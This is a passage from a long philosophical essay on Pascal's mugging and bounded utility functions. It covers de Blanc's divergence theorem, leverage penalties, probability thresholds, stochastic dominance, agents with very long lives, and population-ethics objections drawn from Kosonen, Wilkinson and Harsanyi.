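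De Blanc next converts each record-setting program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis repeats the known results for inputs already tried. For any other input, it searches for a result whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(j). This conversion is computable, so a lower bound on the probability of each new hypothesis is computable too. Let q(j) be the largest reciprocal of these bounds among the programs up to number j. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. In each of those cases, the product of utility and probability has an absolute value of at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

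The theorem applies to every untried action, including walking away from the mugger, because some hypotheses attach a Busy Beaver payoff to walking away. An agent that meets the assumptions therefore can't use expected utility to rank paying above refusing, or even eating breakfast above skipping it.

A sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009), extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. If, for any limit, a program could search for and find a higher utility, then every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. The result assumes that utility depends on the whole sequence of the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption philosophically, since it is like assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family and not about her family. The assumption is easier to accept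 for someone who values years of life that she will experience.

There are several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion, and de Blanc names a bounded utility function as perhaps the simplest. Another is a utility function that no program can calculate, such as that of the agent whose utility for BB(n) years is n. Under an algorithmic prior, her chance of living at least BB(n) years falls at least about as fast as 2^−n, so her expected utility is finite. But she is still reckless enough to exchange a guaranteed BB(1000) years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of BB(10^16) years.

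Critics object that De Blanc's theorem depends mostly on its second assumption. Suppose an agent watches a series of 1s and 0s, and her utility is the number of 1s before the first 0. If she is certain that a fair coin produces the series, her expected utility is exactly 1, although her utility has no upper limit. The theorem doesn't apply to her, because the probability she gives to a run of 1s halves with each further 1, however simple the rule behind the run.

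This is a fair objection to reading the theorem as a general proof that utility must be bounded. But the agent in the example has a finite expectation because she is unable to learn. After a thousand 1s in a row, she still thinks the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1. An agent who takes simple rules seriously, as scientists do, will satisfy something close to de Blanc's assumption.

### What a bound does to the sum

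A bounded utility function makes every such sum converge, whatever the prior. Since probabilities add up to 1, there is a length beyond which all hypotheses together have a probability below one in a million. If utility lies between 0 and 1, these hypotheses contribute less than a millionth to the expected utility of any action, even if all of them promise BB(10000) years. The agent can make that remainder as small as she likes by including longer hypotheses in her calculation. Her utility function needs a lower bound as well as an upper one to handle threats as well as offers.

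AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises its expected rewards under an algorithmic prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. A utility function is continuous if two histories have nearly the same utility whenever they agree for long enough. The utilities of ever longer lives must therefore approach a single finite number, so utility over lifespans is bounded and cannot include a separate reward for endless life.

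Convergence doesn't guarantee that she will keep her wallet. Suppose she expects to live another 40 years, the wallet is worth one day of life to her, and the mugger promises enough extra years to bring her utility almost to its supremum. She should pay if her credence in the promise, multiplied by the utility she has left to gain, exceeds the utility of one day.

| Utility function | Credence above which she pays | The same in bits |
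|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | no limit |
| t/(t + 100) | 1 in 51,000 | 16 |
| t/(t + 1,000,000) | 1 in 365 million | 28 |
| 1 − exp(−t/10^100) | 1 in 4 × 10^102 | 341 |

Pascal's credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion corresponds to 53 bits. At that credence, the agents with the functions t/(t + 100) and t/(t + 1,000,000) refuse whatever the mugger promises. The agent with the exponential function pays, and even Bostrom's original price is enough for her, because 1,000 quadrillion days is a tiny fraction of 10^100 years. Kosonen likewise notes that a very high bound leads to the same payment as no bound at all. (A mugger could also make a bounded agent doubt how close to her supremum she already is, but that takes a different story.)

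### A prior against great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the agent's beliefs rather than her values. If 3↑↑↑3 people exist, only a handful of them can decide the fate of all the others. So a person should assign a probability of roughly 1 in 3↑↑↑3 to being one of that handful. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty.

The penalty still allows people to believe that they can affect an enormous number of lives. In Yudkowsky's example, the reachable universe could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 1 in 10^68. A person needs 226 bits of evidence to overcome that prior, and their eyes supply about a million bits every second.

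For the largest promises, however, no evidence is enough. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger opens a burning portal in the sky and shows her the button that will save a googolplex people. She replies that she can believe in the portal but not the button. Later a colleague brings her simple equations that explain dark energy and fit every observation. She rejects them too, because if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and she could affect them all.

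The penalty leads to more sensible actions than beliefs. Suppose the portal is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he will save 3↑↑↑3 people is then about a billion in 3↑↑↑3, so the expected number of lives saved is about a billion, and she gives him the five dollars. She would do the same if he had promised to save 3↑↑↑4 people, since only the strength of the evidence matters.

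A leverage penalty must be combined with a complexity penalty. Otherwise promises of v lives, v + 1 lives, v + 2 lives and so on would each add one expected life, and the sum would again be infinite. With both penalties, an n-bit hypothesis with payoff v has a weight of (2^−n)/v and contributes 2^−n expected lives. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because a program can't generally compute a lower bound for (2^−n)/v without first determining how large v is.

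The same algebra shows that this remedy is similar to a bounded utility function. A weight of 2^−n/v times a utility of v equals an ordinary weight of 2^−n times a utility of 1. The person with the leverage penalty therefore responds to muggers exactly as if she had an ordinary algorithmic prior and a capped utility function that gives every payoff the same value. But she lowers her probabilities instead of capping her utilities, and this makes her reject good physics. A bounded agent can accept the colleague's equations and still decline to stake everything on them, which seems a strong reason to prefer the bound.

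Yudkowsky was also uneasy about the penalty, because a person following it would hand over money while claiming to be practically certain that it will do no good. He would rather take the portal as a sign that his prior was wrong. He saw no better candidate at the time, but later marked the problem as wide open.

Hanson's reasoning is also harder to apply to one person's lifespan, because the years she might gain belong to her and not to a crowd of strangers. She could treat the years as the crowd and argue that few years in a very long life can determine all the rest. But she would then have to treat the present year as a random draw from her whole life. If she does accept the penalty, no evidence could be strong enough to give her a 40% credence that she will live BB(10000) years. She would therefore have to reject the premise of the lifespan offers instead of choosing between them.

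*Pascal's Mugging* also considers penalising hypotheses that take a lot of time or memory to compute. This would stop the mugger, whose promise takes at least 3↑↑↑↑3 steps to carry out. But the penalty would also favour the view that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because that takes much less computation than real galaxies.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith have each defended Bernoulli's idea of ignoring very small probabilities. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal would keep his wallet without calculating anything. The difficulty is deciding where to put the threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), an essay on LessWrong, argues that very small probabilities violate a hidden assumption of expected utility theory, which would be a principled reason for ignoring them. By its own account, however, its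 definition of "small enough" is still a little arbitrary.

Kosonen examines several versions of the idea of ignoring very small probabilities, and how a trader could exploit people who follow it. She considers violations of the independence axiom particularly troublesome. Suppose a person counts years, ignores chances below one in a million, and prefers a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10^30 extra years to one extra year for certain. If the person must first win a draw with a 1% chance of success to get either prize, the chance of 10^30 years falls to 1 in 10 million, so the person ignores it and prefers the 1% chance of one year.

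A trader can exploit this. He gives her a ticket for the long shot before the draw, and she pays a penny to exchange it for a ticket for the single year. If the draw succeeds, the long shot is back at 1 in 100,000, and she pays another penny to switch back. She then has her original ticket and is two pennies poorer. If the draw fails, she has lost one penny for nothing. She could avoid this by sticking to a plan made before the draw, but she would then have to act against the preferences she has after it.

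A threshold also doesn't affect the choice between a 50% chance of BB(1000) years and a 40% chance of BB(10000) years, because neither chance is small. The agent who counts years takes the 40% chance, and she would still take it if it fell to 20%, to 1% or to one in 999,999. The threshold protects her from muggers, who have to rely on incredible claims, but not from someone who can deliver these lifespans at the stated odds. The threshold would have to be above 40% to make her keep the 50% chance, and she would then also ignore a 40% risk of dying on the operating table.

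### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes replacing expected utility with stochastic dominance. Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument relies on the same principle. Under this rule, a person may choose any option that no other option dominates. A ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads, because the first ticket is at least as likely to pay at least any given amount and more likely to pay $2.

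This looks far too permissive. A 50% chance of 3 units of value doesn't dominate one unit for certain, since it gives a lower chance of getting at least one. But if she cares about all the good in the world, her uncertainty about how much already exists can make the gamble dominant, as uncertainty about the Indus Valley did. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty and examines how much of it is needed to make a gamble dominant.

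The calculation is short if her uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and falls off exponentially on both sides. Let ρ be its scale, the distance over which the probability density falls to about 37%. A chance p of gaining v units then dominates one unit for certain exactly when

p · (1 − exp(−v/ρ)) ≥ 1 − exp(−1/ρ).

For the 50% chance of 3 units, this holds when ρ is at least 2.08 units. The conclusion also applies to agents with bounded utility functions. Tarsney points out that people who accept the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms can add such results to their theory, because a dominated option never has the higher expected utility under a utility function that rises with the total.

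The condition is much harder to meet when the probability p is small. The left side can never exceed p, and the right side is about 1/ρ when ρ is large, so ρ must be at least about 1/p however much the mugger promises. At Pascal's credence, that is about 10^16 happy days. If Pascal's background uncertainty is smaller than that, he may keep his wallet.

This protects Pascal less than it appears to, because 10^16 days is only about 400 billion human lifetimes. Someone who cares about the whole universe and has no idea whether it contains other civilisations could easily be that uncertain, and she would have to pay. But if the mugger's claim takes 1,000 bits to describe, she would have to pay only if the scale of her uncertainty were about 2^1000 units, so refusing is much easier to defend. Someone who cares only about her own lifespan has little background uncertainty, so the rule leaves her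 free to refuse in either case.

It also lets her choose either Busy Beaver lifespan. The 50% chance is more likely to give her at least BB(1000) years, but only the 40% chance can give her more, so neither dominates. With Laplace uncertainty about a background total, the 40% chance would dominate only if ρ were at least 0.62 times BB(1000) years.

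## A long-lived person who may be near the bound

A bounded utility function limits what a mugger can offer, because no promise can add more than the difference between a person's present utility and the supremum. But someone who has already lived for an immense time also has almost nothing left to gain from money, so she may hand over her wallet in return for a fairly modest promise.

### Nineteen units for five dollars

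The LessWrong discussion *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* credits this case to a contributor called Benya. A person's utility function has a supremum of 100. A billion years of life is worth 80 units, a googol years 99, a googolplex years 99.9, and 4↑↑↑↑4 years 100 minus a tiny amount ε. She believes she has lived 4↑↑↑↑4 happy years. A stranger tells her that she is really a billion years old and living in a convincing simulation. He offers to extend her life to a googol years for five dollars.

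Let q be her probability that he is telling the truth. If he is, paying raises her utility from 80 to 99, a gain of 19. If he is lying, she loses whatever the five dollars would have bought her, which is worth some amount c. She should pay if

19q > (1 − q)·c.

If her memories are real, nothing can add more than ε to her utility, so c is at most ε. If she had lived only a googolplex years, she would have 0.1 units left to gain. Even if five dollars could buy all of that, she should pay once q exceeds 0.52%. After 4↑↑↑↑4 years, almost any q is large enough to justify paying. If the stranger's story takes 10,000 bits to state, an algorithmic prior gives it a probability of about 1 in 10^3,010. For a function such as 100·t/(t + 100), ε is far smaller than that probability, at about 10,000 divided by 4↑↑↑↑4.

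An agent who values every year of life equally would keep her money. If five dollars would otherwise buy her one more day, she would pay it for a googol years only if q were above 1 in 4 × 10^102. She would give in to a stranger who promised a long enough life, but Benya's stranger relies on a victim to whom money has become almost worthless, so he doesn't need an enormous promise.

The price falls gradually as she ages. Suppose her utility is t/(t + 100), five dollars buys her one more day, and she expects to live another 40 years. The stranger says that she is really 30 and offers her a life of any length he chooses.

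| Years she believes she has lived | Probability above which she pays |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 62,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 2.1 trillion |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2.1 × 10^18 |

Pascal gave his mugger a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. At that probability, she refuses the mugger when she is a million years old but pays him when she is a billion. A respondent in the LessWrong discussion explains that a bounded agent always has some probability threshold below which no threat or promise can persuade her. However, her threshold changes with age, and no single threshold works for her whole life.

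Even without a mugger, any scheme with a more than negligible chance of helping her if her memories are false will seem a better use of her money than anything that would help her if they are true.

### What she loses by paying

The simplest defence of her choice is that she loses almost nothing by paying. If her memories are real, she already has 100 − ε units, and no number of muggers can take those years away from her. As long as nobody makes her suffer, all the muggings together can lower her utility by at most ε. She accepts that small loss as insurance against the chance that her memories are false.

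This defence is sound given her own utility function, but it may make the function look worse. She could have another 4↑↑↑↑4 happy years ahead and spend all her resources during that time on the remote possibility that her past was fake. A person who would regret this on reflection cares more about those further years than the function allows. She could choose a function that levels off later, but a mugger would only have to wait until she had lived long enough.

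A separate reward for endless life gives her a reason to keep the money. Suppose living for ever is worth 101 units, and spending five dollars on research would raise her chance of it by r. The five dollars are then worth at least r units however long she has lived, so she refuses the stranger if q is below about r/19. But after a long enough life, her decisions will depend almost entirely on her chance of living for ever.

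One respondent argues that a similar mugger is not credible. In a universe that has contained about 10^100 lives, none of which ever showed such powers, the respondent would put the probability that the mugger has them below 10^−120 and would think it much more likely that the immortal was hallucinating. This is a good answer if five dollars still has appreciable value, but after 4↑↑↑↑4 years its value is far below 10^−120 units.

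Another respondent objects that the puzzle misdescribes the person's uncertainty, which is about how long she has lived rather than about her utility function. This is ordinary uncertainty about outcomes, which expected utility theory handles without difficulty. The objection removes any suspicion that bounded utility is incoherent, but it doesn't settle whether she should want her choices to depend on her past.

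### The happiness of the ancient Egyptians

Philosophers first met this problem in population ethics. Wilkinson traces it to Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit, who in the 1980s discussed the view that a world is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because that affects whether the child would raise or lower the average. It seems absurd that the couple should need to know about ancient Egypt to make this decision.

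Wilkinson raises the same objection against people who reject fanaticism. If someone's utility is a bounded function of total welfare, the welfare of the ancient Egyptians helps determine how close the world already is to the bound, so it can affect whether she should take a gamble today. The LessWrong discussion applies this to a single life. A person with amnesia might have to find out how happy her childhood was before deciding what to risk for a happy future.

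The agent with utility t/(t + 100) has this problem even with ordinary lifespans. Suppose she has lived a years and must choose between 100 more years for certain and a chance of 300 more, with immediate death otherwise. Her utility for x further years is

U(a + x) − U(a) = 100x / ((a + 100)(a + x + 100)),

so she is indifferent when the chance of 300 years is

(a + 400) / (3(a + 200)).

At birth, she needs a chance of two thirds. At 200 years old she needs 50%, and after that she needs less. If she is offered a 50% chance, she can't decide until she knows whether she is over 200.

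Her bounded utility function also protects her less against long shots as she ages. At birth, she won't give up one certain year for a chance below 1 in 101, however many years it offers. After a million years, she will give one up for a chance of slightly more than one in a million, if it offers enough years.

A respondent in the LessWrong discussion replies that a bound can be very large. If all the welfare of ancient Egypt counts as one point, the bound might be more than 10^100 points. If we replace the constant 100 in her function with a billion years, varying the length of her past from 0 to 1,000 years changes the chance she requires by less than one part in a million, so historical research would be a waste of time. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong essay in favour of bounded utility, adds that people who do good a little at a time can see when the returns start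 to shrink.

These replies work for people who are far below the level where their utility function starts to flatten, but the long-lived person has passed that level, or thinks she has. Another commenter on the essay objects that if the bound is high enough for the past never to matter, the function is in practice indistinguishable from an unbounded one.

### When the past drops out

The person who asked the question on LessWrong hoped that a bounded function could diminish everything in proportion. A long past would make each future year worth less, but it would reduce the value of whatever she had to give up by the same factor, so her choices would stay the same. The exponential function has this property. With U(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), the gain from x further years after a past of a years is

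U(a + x) − U(a) = exp(−a/τ) · (1 − exp(−x/τ)).

Her past affects only the first factor. If she knows a, this factor multiplies the value of every lottery over further years by the same positive number, so it doesn't change how she ranks them.

If she doesn't know a, suppose that it is independent of the years she may still get. Knowing one would then tell her nothing about the other. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the expected gain from a lottery is

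(average of exp(−a/τ)) · (average of 1 − exp(−x/τ)).

The first average is again the same for every option, so she can ignore it. Two agents would need the following chances of 300 more years to give up a guaranteed 100 more.

| Years already lived | U(t) = t/(t + 100) | U(t) = 1 − exp(−t/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| 200 | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| 1,000 | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| 1 million | 33.3% | 66.5% |

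The two agents make nearly the same choice at birth. By the age of a million, the first chooses almost as if she were maximizing her expected years of life, while the second is still as cautious as at birth.

This also answers a worry in the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* about "utility death", in which a person nearing her bound cares less and less about each new thing until she is too jaded to care at all. The exponential agent's utility gains shrink towards zero, but a small gain in utility isn't a feeling of boredom. She will take exactly the same risks to gain another century of life as she would have taken when young.

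The questioner suggested removing the past a different way, with the philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expected value theory, which averages the differences in utility between two options instead of comparing their average utilities. Respondents pointed out that this changes nothing for a bounded function, since all the averages exist and the two calculations agree. The long-lived person would instead have to subtract the years she has already lived before applying the function, so that every choice starts from zero.

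The agent with utility t/(t + 100) would then go against her own plans. Suppose she is sure to live 1,000 years and will afterwards choose between 100 more years and a 50% chance of 300 more. Planning ahead, she prefers the gamble, because she needs only a 38.9% chance to take it. When the time comes, she starts counting from zero, needs a 66.7% chance and refuses. She would accept a small loss beforehand to commit herself to the gamble. The exponential agent makes the same choices whether or not she starts from zero.

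### Independent pasts and fanaticism

Wilkinson defends only a restricted form of separability, on which adding a background that is independent of both options shouldn't change their ranking. He notes in support that however the background turns out, the person is comparing the same two options with a constant added to each. He thinks a version limited to backgrounds with finitely many possible values would be too weak, because a choice today could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg gamble. The exponential agent fits Wilkinson's principle closely and can ignore even that gamble. The value of exp(−a/τ) always lies between 0 and 1, so its average is finite even if a St Petersburg gamble determined how long the agent has lived.

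But Wilkinson uses this principle, together with stochastic dominance, to prove fanaticism, which a bounded agent rejects. The proof requires a background that could be arbitrarily bad, such as one with a Laplace distribution, but a past lifespan can't be less than zero. If she takes one more year for certain, her total lifespan will be at least a year longer than the shortest past she considers possible. A gamble that might give her no extra time can't guarantee that, so it never stochastically dominates the certain year, and the proof doesn't apply to her.

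Someone who applies an exponential function to all the good and bad in the world has no such defence. The function 1 − exp(−t/τ) falls without limit as t becomes more negative, so it isn't bounded below. If the scale of the Laplace distribution is τ or more, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, and she can't compare them. By Tarsney's formula, a gamble that she would otherwise refuse becomes dominant only when the scale is larger than τ. Any background wide enough to force her to gamble therefore also makes her expected utilities infinite.

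### Linked pasts, threats and other goods

Benya's stranger can still mug the exponential agent, because he can give her more life only if her memories are false. Her payoff therefore isn't independent of her past, and the factor for the past doesn't cancel. If she believes she has lived a years and he says she has lived b, the factor is exp(−b/τ) for his promise and exp(−a/τ) for the five dollars.

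Let τ be one million years, and suppose again that five dollars buys a day. If a mugger promises her a long life whatever her past, she pays only if her credence in the promise is more than 1 in 365 million, however old she is. If the mugger instead says that her memory of the last 100 million years is false, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10^52. For the agent with utility t/(t + 100), that second threshold is about 1 in 2 × 10^16. The exponential function makes her choices independent of an unrelated past, but it leaves her much more exposed to a mugger who says her memory of the past is false.

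In the LessWrong discussion, the questioner imagines two altruists with the same bounded utility function, one in a utopia and the other in a world full of misery, and asks whether the same threat should influence them equally. A respondent expects their thresholds to differ but thinks the difference will hardly ever matter.

Suppose a person's utility is s/(|s| + 100), where s is her happy years minus her years of suffering. Her utility then lies between −1 and 1. A mugger threatens her with an immense period of suffering unless she gives up one happy day. At s = 0, she gives up the day if her credence in the threat is above 1 in 36,500. At s = 1,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 8.4 million, because she has more to lose and values the day less. At s = −1,000, the threshold is 1 in 400,000, about 21 times higher than at s = 1,000.

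The past matters again when she weighs further years against something other than years. Suppose she also cares about keeping a promise to a friend, and keeping it adds a fixed amount to her utility, however long she has lived. With τ at one million years, another year is worth about 22,000 times less to her after ten million years than it was at birth, while keeping the promise is worth as much as before. She will then give up years of life for things that would once have seemed trivial. She could avoid this only if the value of keeping the promise shrank by the same factor, which is hard to justify if she values it for her friend's sake.

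### Only one scale

No other bounded function makes the past irrelevant in this way. Suppose that utility always rises with lifespan, that U(0) is 0, and that a known past never changes how she ranks lotteries over further years. Then U(a + x) − U(a) and U(x) describe the same preferences over x. Since a utility function is unique up to scale and zero point, there is a positive number k(a) such that

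U(a + x) = U(a) + k(a)·U(x).

Swapping a and x gives U(a + x) = U(x) + k(x)·U(a). If we set the two expressions equal, it follows that (1 − k(a))/U(a) is the same number for every a above 0. Call it c. Then k(a) = 1 − c·U(a), and substituting this into the first equation gives

k(a + x) = k(a)·k(x).

For a rising U, this leaves three possibilities. If k is always 1, utility is proportional to the number of years. If k grows exponentially, so does utility. If k shrinks exponentially, utility is proportional to 1 − exp(−t/τ), which is the only bounded case. Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion. If her past could contain more suffering than happiness, no function bounded on both sides would work, because 1 − exp(−t/τ) has no lower limit.

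The exponential function has only one scale, τ, which makes it hard to distinguish BB(1000) years from BB(10000) years. The indifference probability lies between 1% and 99% only if τ is between about 0.2 and 100 times BB(1000) years.

Even a τ in the right range would work badly for her in other cases. She would compare lifespans by expected years whenever they were short enough for anyone to write in digits, so she would exchange a sure 80 years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^15 years. She would also be almost indifferent between BB(10000) and BB(100000) years. The functions built on the Busy Beaver index can separate several such pairs, but a person who uses one has to take her past into account.

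Combining exponentials doesn't avoid this. Suppose half of her utility comes from a function with τ = 100 years and half from one with τ = 10^100 years. At birth, she would give up a certain 100 more years only for at least a 32% chance of 10^102 more. After 1,000 years, the first half has almost levelled off, and a chance of 1 in 35,000 is enough. The longer she lives, the more she chooses like someone who has only the longer scale.

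When only a person's own life is at stake, it seems easier to give up independence from her past than the ability to distinguish several enormous lifespans. Considering how long one has already lived before taking a risk is much less strange than consulting an Egyptologist. Someone who has had a thousand good years may reasonably risk the next hundred for a prize that she would have refused to gamble for at twenty.

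## Enormous numbers of lives instead of years

A person who risks her next hundred years for a longer life bears the loss herself if the gamble fails. When the payoff is a number of lives, the losers and the winners can be different people. A good life is also worth as much to the last person who gets one as to the first. A bound that seems reasonable for one person's years may therefore be harder to accept for lives.

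### Ten lives for certain

In an online discussion of bounded utility, a commenter considers an agent whose utility is U(n) = 1 − 1/n², where n is the number of people living good lives, and U(0) = 0. Ten good lives for certain have a utility of 0.99. A 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 good lives, with nobody alive otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.9, so the agent chooses the ten. The commenter finds this preference monstrous when 3↑↑↑3 people are already alive and face a 10% risk that all of them will die, because the agent would kill all but ten of them to remove the risk.

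A defender can reply that this function levels off far too early. It gives one good life the same utility as none, and it gives two good lives three quarters of the maximum utility. With n/(n + 10^12) instead, ten lives have a utility of about 10^−11, and the agent kills no one. But this agent would kill all but ten trillion people to remove the 10% risk, because ten trillion lives have a utility of 0.909. Any bounded function that depends only on the number of lives leads to such a choice at some number. This is the same timidity as before, but here the agent's caution harms other people.

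Another reply is that a bounded function can depend on more than the number of lives. Suppose half of the agent's utility comes from 1 − 1/n² and half from the share of the people now alive who survive. Killing all but ten of the 3↑↑↑3 people then has a utility of about 0.495, and accepting the risk has an expected utility of 0.9, so the agent doesn't kill anyone. But using the share also has odd effects. Ten survivors out of ten have a utility of 0.995, while a million survivors out of two million have only 0.75. An agent that could decide which of these groups will exist would choose the ten.

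### Better for no one and worse for someone

The first chapter of Kosonen's thesis raises a more general objection to a theory that ranks outcomes by total welfare, the sum of how good each person's life is for that person. The theory ranks gambles by the average of f(total welfare), where f is a bounded function that always rises. Kosonen shows that this conflicts with a principle called ex ante Pareto. Under this principle, one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

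Suppose we measure welfare W in good years, with a year of misery counting as −1, and let f(W) = W/(W + 100). Suppose also that Alice is the only person who exists, and that the option with the highest average number of good years is best for her. She can have 100 years for certain, or a coin flip between 250 years and nothing. The coin flip is better for her, since it gives 125 years on average. But the expected value of f is only 0.357 for the coin flip, compared with 0.5 for the certain 100 years, so the theory recommends the 100 years, which is worse for the only person affected.

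Applying the same bounded function to Alice's own prospects makes her ranking match the theory's when she is the only person, but this fix fails once somebody else exists. Suppose a coin will be tossed, and Alice must choose between Safe, which gives her 100 good years either way, and Risky, which gives her 300 on heads and 50 on tails. Whatever she chooses, Bob gets 100 good years on heads and a neutral life, in which good and bad cancel out, on tails.

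| Option | Alice on heads | Alice on tails | Average utility for Alice | Average utility of the total with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| Risky | 300 | 50 | 0.542 | 0.567 |

Risky is better for Alice, and the two options are equally good for Bob, yet the theory ranks Safe above Risky. If Alice were alone, her 200 extra years on heads would add 0.25 to the utility of the total. Bob's 100 years on heads reduce that gain to 0.133. On tails Bob adds nothing to the total, so Alice's loss still lowers its utility by 0.167.

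Kosonen's own example replaces Bob with a large number of other people, which makes the conflict much more severe. Let f(W) = W/(W + 10^20), and suppose that BB(1000) happy strangers will exist on heads, while Alice will be alone on tails. The theory then implies that giving Alice another hundred years on heads is not worth shortening her life by a single second on tails.

No other choice of f avoids the problem. Suppose Alice can stay as she is or take a fair bet that would add δ to her welfare or subtract δ from it. If taking the bet were never worse overall, however much welfare other people had, then each further δ of total welfare would add at least as much utility as the one before. Utility would have no upper limit. By the same reasoning in the other direction, if declining were never worse, utility would have no lower limit. So with a function bounded on both sides, the theory sometimes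 opposes the bet and sometimes favours it, depending on how well off everyone else is. Alice's own interest in the bet doesn't change with the welfare of strangers, so the theory must sometimes go against it. (If the bet makes no difference to her on balance, a tiny bonus for taking or declining it produces a strict conflict.)

For example, let f(s) = s/(|s| + 100), where the total s can be negative, and apply the same function to Alice alone. If she is at −100, a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing 50 is good for her, because it raises her average utility from −0.5 to −0.467. But if the total in the world, including her, is 1,000, the bet lowers the average utility of the total from 0.9091 to 0.9089. Because other people are happy, the theory implies that a miserable person should be denied a gamble that is good for her.

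With the exponential function f(W) = 1 − exp(−W/100), Risky is again better for Alice and Safe is again better overall. Bob's welfare doesn't cancel out because it depends on the same coin as Alice's.

### Which premise to give up

Harsanyi's theorem explains why the conflict is hard to avoid. If expected utility theory holds both for each person's good and for the overall good, and ex ante Pareto connects them, then overall utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes ex ante Pareto as the link between moral and individual evaluations. If everyone has the same weight and there is no limit to how many people there could be, the sum is unbounded.

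One might deny that there could be arbitrarily many people. If the universe had room for at most 10^50 lives, and each life had limited welfare, total welfare itself would be bounded. Kosonen replies that this helps only someone who is certain of the limit, since any credence in larger populations brings the problem back. A limit of 10^50 lives would also be too high to stop most muggers.

Others reject ex ante Pareto. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not fully defined, for reasons that go back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege's work on names. Suppose a doctor knows that Alice and Bob are in beds 1 and 2 but not who is in which. One treatment gives the patient in bed 1 a hundred years and the other patient nothing, and another gives each patient 49 years. The unequal treatment is better for both patients if we identify them by name, since each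 then expects 50 years, but if we identify them by bed number, it is better for one and much worse for the other. This problem for the principle seems less serious in Kosonen's case, where the choice affects only Alice and everyone knows who she is.

One could also give up expected utility theory for the overall good. That alone may not be enough, because *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends Harsanyi's theorem to populations of different sizes without assuming expected utility theory for society. Kosonen would rather ignore very small probabilities than bound utility, but admits that this violates ex ante Pareto too. In one of her examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, and everybody enjoys a few seconds of excitement. If there are ten million people in the crowd and the falling bullet is sure to kill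 one of them, each person's risk is one in ten million. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million must say that the shot is good for everyone, although it is certain to kill somebody.

The remaining premise is that overall goodness is a sum in which every life counts equally. The proposals for a bound differ mainly in how they modify this sum.

### Where to put the bound

The simplest proposal is to bound the utility of each life and add across lives. If a life of t good years contributes t/(t + 100), each person can contribute at most 1. This satisfies ex ante Pareto when the same function measures what is good for each person, and it recommends Risky for Alice whatever happens to Bob. It also implies that three lives of 80 years, worth 1.33 together, are better than one life of BB(10000) years, which many people would accept. But the number of lives has no limit, so an agent who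 follows this proposal is as reckless with other people's lives as someone who counts years is with her own lifespan. She would give up a billion good lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^22. A mugger could still exploit her by offering to save more people instead of offering longer lives.

Limiting the value of additional people without limiting the value of each life has the reverse problem, because a mugger could offer to create one person and give her 3↑↑↑3 units of utility. A reader raised this objection with Blair, a LessWrong writer who had proposed that utility should rise ever more slowly as population grows.

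Bounding the total stops both kinds of mugger. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests adding up everyone's welfare and maximising the expected value of a bounded function of the sum, such as its arctangent. This rule can rank any gambles over finite populations. The essay also raises the question of why one should add up welfare at all. This is a good question, because anyone who bounds the total can no longer defend adding by appeal to Harsanyi's theorem.

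A LessWrong commenter sketched a more elaborate version. Divide the world into individuals and short stretches of time, and rate each person's happiness in each stretch from −1 to 1. Call these ratings local utilities. For some tiny positive number h, overall utility is

1/h · tanh(sum of atanh(h · local utility)).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is almost exactly a straight line of slope 1 near zero. Its inverse is atanh. For one person and one stretch, the two functions cancel and leave the local utility unchanged. When totals are modest, both functions are nearly straight lines, so the formula roughly adds the local utilities. When totals are huge, tanh levels off, and overall utility stays between −1/h and 1/h. The table treats each stretch as a day of complete happiness and sets h to 10^−20.

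| Happy days, over all people | Overall utility | As a share of the plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.99997 × 10^18 | 99.997% |
| 10^20 | 0.76 × 10^20 | 76% |
| 10^21 | practically 10^20 | 10% |
| 3↑↑↑3 | practically 10^20 | practically 0 |

The formula also gives a simple rule for combining groups. If one group has utility a and another has utility b, together they have

(a + b) / (1 + h²ab),

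which is how velocities add in special relativity, with 1/h in place of the speed of light. Two groups that each have half the maximum get 80% of it together.

Under this function, ten happy lives of 80 years are worth about 3 × 10^−15 of the maximum, so the agent leaves the 3↑↑↑3 people alone in the original example. But 10^16 such lives are worth 99.4% of the maximum, and the agent would not trade them for a 99% chance of any number of them. The commenter called the formula an ad hoc trick and did not propose it as anyone's real values.

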